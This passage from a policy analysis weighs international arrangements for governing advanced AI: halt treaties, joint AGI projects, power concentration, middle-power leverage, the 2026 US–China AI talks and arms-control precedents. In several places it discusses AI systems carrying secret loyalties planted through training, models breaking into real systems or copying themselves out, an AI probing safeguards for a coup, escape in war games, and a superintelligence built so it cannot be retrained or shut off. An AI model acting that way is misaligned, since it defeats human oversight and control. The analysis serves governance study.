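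They would also need to review the rules for leaving. Finke's four months' notice is already shorter than the notice required by most of the 86 international agreements in one earlier study. If companies learned to build data centres faster, or inspectors had to restrict smaller ones, an outsider could catch up before that notice expired. Gan has not modelled repeated renewals, but suggests they could make cooperation easier, because each country would risk losing future agreements as well as the current one.

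When an agreement starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. *Additional research for Plan A* describes covert projects as much more worrying if the agreement begins after AI has automated coding, and favours starting well before then. If the agreement started earlier, a covert project would begin with weaker AI and need longer to catch up, giving inspectors more time to find it.

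## Who would hold power under a cooperative arrangement?

Whoever ran a long-lasting agreement would have authority over the world's most powerful technology for years. The United States and China could avoid a war and keep their AI under control, yet leave a few officials or executives free to dominate everyone else. This objection applies at least as strongly to racing, although critics often raise it against cooperation.

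The table applies it to five arrangements. A condominium is joint rule by two powers, which here means the United States and China setting AI rules for the whole world.

| Arrangement | Who could gain too much power | Main check | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| National race | The winning company's executives, or the head of government | Courts, legislators and voters | Secrecy and haste keep them from acting in time |
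| Halt policed by surveillance | Police and intelligence agencies | Narrow legal powers and foreign inspectors | Governments use the powers against their critics |
| Joint project with a monopoly | The project's managers or its largest member | Voting rules and divided control of the hardware | The largest member seizes what is on its soil |
| US–China condominium | The two governments | Each watches the other | They make deals at everyone else's expense |
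| Companies with global shareholders | The chief executive or the host government | Boards and property law | A chief executive with AGI ignores the board, or the government takes over |

Scher and colleagues expect that, if nothing changes, a private company will build superintelligence, possibly with government help, and perhaps one to ten people will control it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that problems could start earlier, because one to three companies might take over most jobs while choosing their AIs' values in private. A slight bias in a popular chatbot could swing an election without anyone noticing, and governments would have less reason to care about citizens whose work they no longer needed.

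A halt has a big advantage because nobody would have a superintelligence to abuse. Governments would gain powers to track chips and monitor researchers, but Scher and colleagues point out that the United States already inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of nuclear research. A government could still turn the new powers on its critics, but people have sometimes managed to reverse this familiar kind of abuse. They would have much less chance of reversing abuse by a ruler with an obedient superintelligence.

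The use of force is a harder problem for a halt. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) presents the proposed treaty as a defensive military alliance, like past alliances between former enemies who faced an urgent common threat. The United States and China would supply most of its strength and would at first be the only members of its council, so they would begin by governing the halt jointly. The council could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI, but presumably only if both governments agreed.

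If Washington and Beijing each held a veto, the vetoes would protect them from each other but not protect anyone else. For example, the two governments could agree to overlook each other's use of AI against their own citizens. Plan A reduces this danger by letting companies in several countries reach the same level, so that AI becomes an ordinary product with many sellers. Kokotajlo thinks slowing down and publishing research would be enough to let others catch up, but they would also need chips, which the leading countries could refuse to sell.

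Bostrom's shareholder model has a different weakness. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) objects that company boards are neither designed nor tested for controlling political power. A chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once the AGI was finished. If the board did keep control, power would rest with the largest shareholders, who are a small part of society in any country. Forethought expects the host government to step in before that happened, creating a national project in a hurry and without foreign partners.

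### Seizing a project from inside

A coup normally needs willing soldiers, officials and engineers. AI that could do their jobs would remove the need to persuade them. A project director or a president could keep the newest system for private use, have it look for gaps in the safeguards, and replace any staff who objected.

MacAskill's joint project would rely on its divided model weights and shutdown switches to prevent this. He also expects a coalition of democracies to behave better than a single democracy. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, but one who did would make a national project unsafe, while a coalition would still be safe if its typical leader did not.

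That argument holds only for decisions the coalition makes together. With 52% of the votes, the United States could make most decisions alone, so the American president's character would matter far more than the typical leader's. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* also counts enforcement as a major decision, and the United States could block any major decision. If it broke the treaty, its partners' only recourse would be the switches.

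### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve everyone but works for one person or group. A few insiders could create such a loyalty by tampering with the system's training. If the system helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and the people who planned it would not need to act until those successors were running ministries and armies.

MacAskill's draft would require the project to prevent its AI from being loyal to any single country or person. But a written rule cannot show what an AI has learned, and tests may not reveal it either, so someone outside the project has to be able to look for tampering. Plan A's published research would give outsiders a good chance of finding crude attempts, but a careful insider would hide the tampering in the training data that stayed secret.

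### A coalition that outgrows its members

A joint project could also end up ruling the world without anyone planning it. Its board would decide what the AGI valued and whom it obeyed when its instructions were unclear. Forethought thinks that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the project might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The project could still choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to.

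Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding parts for chip factories. They would find it harder to restrain a coalition that included the chip suppliers and many of the strongest armies. Adding members protects against a dictator in one country, but it also removes some of the outsiders who could have stopped the project.

Forethought's main safeguard is to make the first agreement temporary, so that people could design a permanent one later with AI's help. But superintelligence could arrive long before MacAskill's five-year deadline, and the members who did best under the temporary rules would have little reason to give them up. Forethought would also fix each country's share of the votes, because if votes followed population, a country could take over by creating digital citizens, or by using artificial wombs and robots to raise the children. Forethought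 concedes that fixed shares could become badly out of proportion as populations changed.

Forethought would admit only democracies to the governing coalition, partly because of a survey of people in 24 countries. Overall, 64% said that rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to a government that represents 100 million people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, and that including all 8 billion would add only one or two more. Measuring representation in orders of magnitude makes exclusion look minor, even though the nine founding members MacAskill proposes would leave out more than seven billion people.

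### One project or several

MacAskill writes in his Forethought proposal that most of the benefit of an international project would come from combining a monopoly on AGI with limits that stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. But a monopoly makes those limits harder to maintain.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, 2024) argues that a single project would concentrate power more than several competing ones. Competing developers have the skill and the motive to expose each other's misconduct. They also have to sell their best systems to keep their customers, which spreads the technology. A single project could imitate this by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could bar it from lobbying or buying media companies. But a project that became powerful enough could drop these policies, whereas a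 company that stopped selling its best models would lose business to its competitors.

Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that a monopoly would reduce racing much. If several Western companies remained, regulation could restrain them, and they would sometimes compete to look safer. China might respond to a single project by centralising its own work, trying harder to steal the model, or blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically harder to slow down later, even with a longer lead. Hadshar and Davidson lean against centralising, but their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident it would be good.

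Their argument was about a project tied closely to the American government. MacAskill's version adds eight other governments with their own reasons to object, which answers part of that argument. But those governments would have the least influence after AGI, when the United States no longer needed their chips and talent and the danger of a takeover was greatest.

Suppose several regulated projects carry a 20% risk of losing control of AI and a 5% risk that somebody uses it to seize power. If a monopoly halved the risk of losing control but tripled the risk of a seizure, the total would still be about 25%. Nobody has good estimates for any of these numbers, so MacAskill's claim depends heavily on how well the limits would work.

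The main benefit MacAskill sees in a monopoly is time to slow down, but there are also other ways to get that time. If the United States and China could enforce a shared ceiling, as in Plan A, several projects would have time to slow down, and more outsiders would be watching them. MacAskill's case is stronger if China refuses a deal, because an allied monopoly would at least stop Western companies from racing each other, though the project would still be racing China.

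### What middle powers can bargain with

The term "middle power" has no settled definition, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes. In discussions of AI it usually means advanced economies other than the United States and China, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

Middle powers learned how dependent they were on the United States in June 2026, when Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and Fable, the more limited public version. According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), the order came less than two weeks after Anthropic extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Washington also stopped OpenAI from releasing a new model publicly. It later lifted both restrictions.

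The think tank Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers could approach American spending on AI, citing an estimate of nearly $286 billion for private AI investment in the United States in 2025. Middle powers' leverage comes from the supply chain instead. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) point out that withholding ASML's chipmaking machines could cut any country off from advanced chips, and Chatham House suggests that countries concentrate on becoming indispensable in one part of the chain. Winter-Levy and colleagues think such chokepoints are useful in almost every future. They would be most valuable if AI advanced quickly and the best models were far ahead of cheap alternatives, which is also when middle powers would have the most to lose.

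However, this leverage works slowly. A ban on new chip-making machines would not switch off data centres already running, so it would have little effect on a country months from superintelligence.

A Forethought essay on middle powers argues that, if the United States denied them its best AI, they should also be ready to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. The United States is trying to prevent this. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supply chains for AI, has about two dozen members. China launched a rival World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that American officials drafted a letter warning 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps.

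Kazakhstan joined both the US and Chinese AI blocs within three weeks. It has minerals that both sides want and cheap electricity for data centres. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs* (2026) quotes an analyst who calls such places "swing countries". Countries that make chips and chip equipment have less freedom. According to Park's Korean report *US signs "AI supply chain protection" agreement with allies to counter China* (2026), South Korea, Japan, Britain and others signed a declaration with the United States in November on protecting AI technology that could give a hostile power a military advantage, and the Netherlands and Germany were due to follow. After signing, these countries would find it harder to make a credible threat to sell to China.

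Forethought's essay suggests that middle powers also host data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. If either side broke the agreement, the other could retaliate, the host by cutting power to the data centres and the United States by withdrawing access to the models. The bargain is fairly balanced as long as American companies need the foreign sites. The host would have little leverage once those companies had enough computing power at home.

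### Whether shared benefits would buy compliance

Suppose MacAskill's project made $10 trillion a year and set aside 10% for countries that kept the rules, with half of that divided equally among them and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, a country of 50 million people would receive about $5.8 billion, or $115 a person, and China would receive about $90 billion, or $64 a person. The United States would earn $5.2 trillion on its own shares, about $15,000 a person, although it would also have paid for just over half the project.

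Payments like these would matter to a poor country, but they would not persuade China to stop training frontier models. Access to the project's models and to trade in AI products is worth more. Countries that kept the rules would also receive a "fair share" of newly valuable resources, though the draft does not define "fair share". Forethought's essay gives a reason to think access alone could make countries rich. AI creates value only when combined with factories, skilled workers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. This argument assumes that several companies compete to sell AI cheaply, which a monopoly would prevent.

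Access is also a good tool for enforcement, because the project could withdraw it from a cheater within hours. But access can be withdrawn from an honest partner just as easily, as American allies found in June. MacAskill's draft offers some protection by making a country's standing a major decision. If removing a country from the list took two-thirds of the votes, the United States could not do it alone, but if adding one took two-thirds, the United States could keep any country off.

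The leading countries would have even less reason to comply with the agreement. Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Reputation matters most to a country that gains from trade, and Finke is uncertain whether countries with advanced AI would still gain much from trading with countries that lacked it.

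### Keeping shared systems out of military use

A project described as civilian could still strengthen its members' armed forces. In MacAskill's draft, the promise to respect other countries' sovereignty also forbids persecuting people at home. This promise would rule out conquest, but it would not stop a member from using the project's models to design missiles or plan its defence, and preparations for defence often look like preparations for attack.

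The draft's rules would let the founders go further and require every model to refuse weapons work, because setting limits on a model's values is a major decision. Releasing a model is also a major decision, so any four founders other than the United States could block a military version. Controlling what members did with an approved model would be much harder. A model that refused to design a missile might still improve the materials, software and factories needed to build it.

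The project could keep its models in its own data centres and check what members asked them to do. Armed forces would strongly dislike this, because their allies might be able to read their war plans. The Pentagon refused to accept even two restrictions from Anthropic, an American supplier. CERN's founding convention keeps it out of military work, but no army depends on CERN, so nuclear inspections may be a better guide. Countries without nuclear weapons can take nuclear material out of inspection to fuel submarines, and an AI treaty could easily end up with a similar exemption.

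Middle powers might not want a strictly civilian project either. Forethought's essay advises them to demand the same access for their armed forces as the American military gets, because they fear falling behind more than they fear military AI in general. It also advises them to press for military AI that obeys international law, and for the right to see the rules that govern AI systems inside the American government.

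Forethought's most ambitious proposal is a superintelligence that would refuse to help the United States crush other countries. The United States would have to be unable to retrain it, switch it off or build a stronger replacement, which would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI. Forethought admits this might seem insane to Americans. Inspectors would also have to judge whether people could ever take that power back, a judgement Forethought compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

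A more modest rule would be easier to check. Members could keep the most capable models in jointly monitored data centres, bar all their armed forces from using them, and let their militaries use weaker models that many countries already had. Militaries could still use AI in war, but no member could gain a sudden military lead from the shared project without the others noticing.

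## Are governments willing to agree?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about the dangers of AI and to warn each other about serious accidents. Neither had offered to limit what its own developers may build. A halt, a supervised slowdown and a joint project would all require such limits.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with moving the two countries toward a more pragmatic dialogue on AI. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would achieve. In September, Chinese and US officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington,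 and by 26 September both governments had announced further talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

The United States and China published separate texts. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the Chinese State Council's statement. The passages on AI nearly match, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the State Council writes "AI". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses the new name for the whole technology. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, and might never cover AI that far outperforms human experts.

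The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military pledge.

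| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | "SI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, next meeting by November | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, next meeting in November | What the talks should produce |
| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" | What counts as an incident, who runs the channel, what happens after a warning |
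| Armed forces | No major military operation without a human involved | Xi said AI must always remain under human control | What "major" and "involved" mean, and how anyone would check |

The announcements are not legally binding, set no limits on AI, and provide for no inspections or penalties. In September, the two armed forces had also not yet signed a related memorandum on crisis communication. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) said they would sign it "as soon as possible".

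It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech in which Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the warning channel. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a date for the talks. Neither Bessent's account of Shenzhen nor Xinhua's mentions a session of the dialogue. EconoTimes adds that Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release. Including these checks would bring the talks much closer to the proposals for common rules, but China's public summary does not list the topic.

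Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They may also have to decide there what happens to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The first AI dialogue took place within the trade talks, so a new tariff dispute could also interrupt the discussions about AI.

### What a warning channel could do

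If an American company's model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, as models broke into other real systems in 2026, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers. A working communication channel would let Washington quickly explain that it was an accident and how to stop the model. Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe it, because a deliberate attacker could send the same message.

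Governments would also need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report. Nobody has said which ones are, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

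The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem gradually. Their 1963 hotline gave leaders a way to communicate, and later agreements specified when they had to use it or other channels. From 1971, each side had to tell the other immediately about an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. From 1988, each had to give at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile test, including the launch and impact areas. An AI agreement could require each government to warn the other within hours if a model copied itself outside its developer's systems or entered the other country's networks. Neither government would have to admit inspectors or slow down its developers.

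The military pledge addresses another way a crisis could start. It goes further than Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a list of targets counts as "involved", and a foreign government would find it very hard to prove that nobody had approved the list. The pledge would also leave both countries free to train a superintelligence. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect it.

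### American resistance to limits

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Rendall and colleagues cite a September 2026 New York Times report in which Trump says a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI. In September 2025, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

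That position rules out a UN agency more clearly than a deal with China. The September announcements show that Trump will make arrangements directly with Xi, and most proposals for a halt or slowdown start with those two countries. But Berkowitz notes that Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in AI, and Bessent says American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A shared ceiling on capabilities would require Washington to give up that lead.

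American chip policy is meant to preserve it. AsiaOne reports that on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said after the meeting that the United States had curtailed this remote access. Ng says the restrictions have created new friction between the two governments.

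### How China's shortage of chips affects a deal

Bessent says the most advanced AI chip China can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, which is in the company's second tier. He thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips, though he has an interest in saying that export controls work. If he is right, Chinese developers will struggle to match the largest American training runs.

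An enforced tie appeals more to the country that is behind, because the leader would give up a better chance of winning. The earlier worked example valued victory at 100, a tie at 50, and losing or a catastrophe at 0, and assumed a 5% risk of catastrophe under mutual restraint. Suppose a race carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and the United States has an 85% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Racing is then worth 59.5 to the United States and 10.5 to China. A tie would be worth 47.5 to each, so China would want it and the United States would refuse.

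On these numbers, the United States would prefer a tie to a race only if it put the risk of catastrophe from a race above 44%. If its chance of winning fell to 60%, a risk above 21% would be enough. A smaller lead therefore makes the United States more willing to agree. Export controls, if they work, make it less willing, because they make victory look more likely.

The two countries don't have to benefit equally from a tie. If the United States got 70% of the benefits of restraint and China 30%, they could expect 66.5 and 28.5, and both would do better than in a race. But China would have to trust a stronger partner to keep giving it its share. A deal that froze computing power at today's levels would be particularly hard for China to accept, since the United States could leave it and win. China refused to join American and Russian nuclear arms talks in 2020 partly because it had a few hundred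 warheads and they had thousands.

Export controls could also make an agreement harder to verify. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further restrictions will push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own supply. Inspectors can track chips from a few well-known suppliers much more easily than chips from new Chinese factories. Each year without an agreement could therefore leave more chips outside the supply chain that inspectors understand best.

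### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

If China were determined to reach superintelligence first, it would have little interest in a genuine limit. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public evidence that it is. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, and others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and Rendall and colleagues compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain overstated foreign threats.

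China's published policy mostly supports their view. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through industry and public services, and aims for over 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. In Washington, Xi told Trump that the two countries might compete over AI but could cooperate even more, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The small number of H200 orders also supports their view, because a government in a desperate hurry would buy every chip it could get.

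There is also evidence on the other side. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The month before, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had said that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the ultimate goal. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests that the authorities regard these people's knowledge as a strategic asset. The lack of H200 orders could also mean that China is preparing for a long race in which it cannot depend on American suppliers.

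Xi's calls for cooperation are weak evidence of China's intentions, because a country that is behind loses little by calling for restraint. Actions that are hard to reverse would be better evidence. Merging its leading developers, concentrating its best chips at one site or stopping its companies from publishing their models would suggest that China intends to race. Inviting foreign inspectors into a chip factory would be good evidence that it doesn't.

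Current public evidence suggests that China's government wants to use AI throughout its economy and stop depending on American chips, while some Chinese companies want superintelligence. So Rendall and colleagues are probably right that the government is not yet racing, though a secret project remains possible. American developers can still feel pressure to hurry if Chinese companies are only months behind. China might also start racing if it decided that the United States was about to win.

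### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives, and reports each year on the evidence about AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss policy. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules or inspect anyone, and neither covers military AI.

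The United States opposed the panel. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. So many governments will support an international assessment of AI, but most of them have no frontier developers to restrain. China has more to gain from supporting the UN's work, because it can present itself as the cooperative power without accepting any limits.

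The panel could still make agreement easier by giving governments a common account of the risks. A credible assessment might change the mind of a leader who thinks racing is safe. Governments created the UN's climate panel in 1988 and signed a convention on climate change four years later. The same pace would be too slow if takeoff began in 2027. An administration that rejects the panel is also unlikely to take its advice.

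### Why earlier agreements held or failed

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Each country could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. For more than a decade the treaty gave both countries useful information, and neither could gain much by hiding a few extra missiles. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The treaty, which could be extended only once, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin ended a summit with calls for fewer nuclear weapons, according to a Straits Times headline linked in Ng's report.

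An AI agreement could break down in the same way over Taiwan, which Xi raised in both Washington and Shenzhen. If AI inspections stopped during a takeoff, one country might gain a decisive lead within months. By contrast, neither the United States nor Russia gained a sudden advantage when nuclear inspections stopped, because each could still destroy the other.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to give other countries time to respond if Iran tried to build a bomb. Before the deal, Iran would have needed two or three months to produce enough material for one. Limits on its uranium and centrifuges extended that to about a year, and international inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. Trump still withdrew the United States in 2018, arguing that the deal was too weak and too short. Iran began breaking the limits the following year. The United States and Israel bombed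 Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, and the United States was at war with Iran by September 2026 (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

That deal had good inspections but did not survive a change of government. President Obama had never submitted it to the Senate, so his successor could leave easily. The 2026 arrangements on AI are even less formal and depend heavily on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press in September that the new contacts between the two countries' lower-level officials and armed forces looked like an attempt to make the relationship more durable. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but also much harder to get, because two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it.

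The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and almost every country belongs to it, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The United States gave up little by joining, because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheaters. In 2025 Trump proposed using AI to verify the convention, so he does not object to every kind of international verification.

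A promise by the United States and China not to build superintelligence would have the same weakness if nobody could check it. Frontier AI is easier to monitor than biology for now, because it needs large numbers of specialised chips. As algorithms improve and smaller clusters become dangerous, AI will become harder to monitor and more like biology, where a small laboratory can do forbidden work with equipment that mostly has legitimate uses.

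The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of the four. Every country in the United Nations has joined it, and they have stopped making nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Companies could develop substitutes, and the largest producer, DuPont, expected to sell them. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, gave poorer countries extra time, and set up a fund to help with their costs. Members can also speed up the agreed cuts without negotiating a new treaty. An AI agreement could use the same incentives but would need an even faster way to change its limits.

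Governments would find a substitute for superintelligence much harder to accept. Existing models and specialised systems could provide many of the economic benefits, but not the power that a government might hope to gain over its rivals. Cheating would also have to be detected faster than it was for ozone. After 2012, factories in eastern China began using CFC-11, a banned chemical, again. Scientists reported the rise in emissions in 2018 and traced much of it to China the following year. The Chinese authorities then cracked down, and emissions fell. The ozone layer could recover from a delay of several years, but undetected work on superintelligence could make the agreement irrelevant in that time.

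Fear has sometimes made governments act faster. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The September announcements on AI followed weeks of public calls for stricter regulation. But the Baruch Plan failed despite the fear that followed Hiroshima. In Kokotajlo's war games, agreement usually came only after a superintelligence had escaped. A frightening accident with a weaker system might lead to an agreement sooner, if governments had already worked out the terms.
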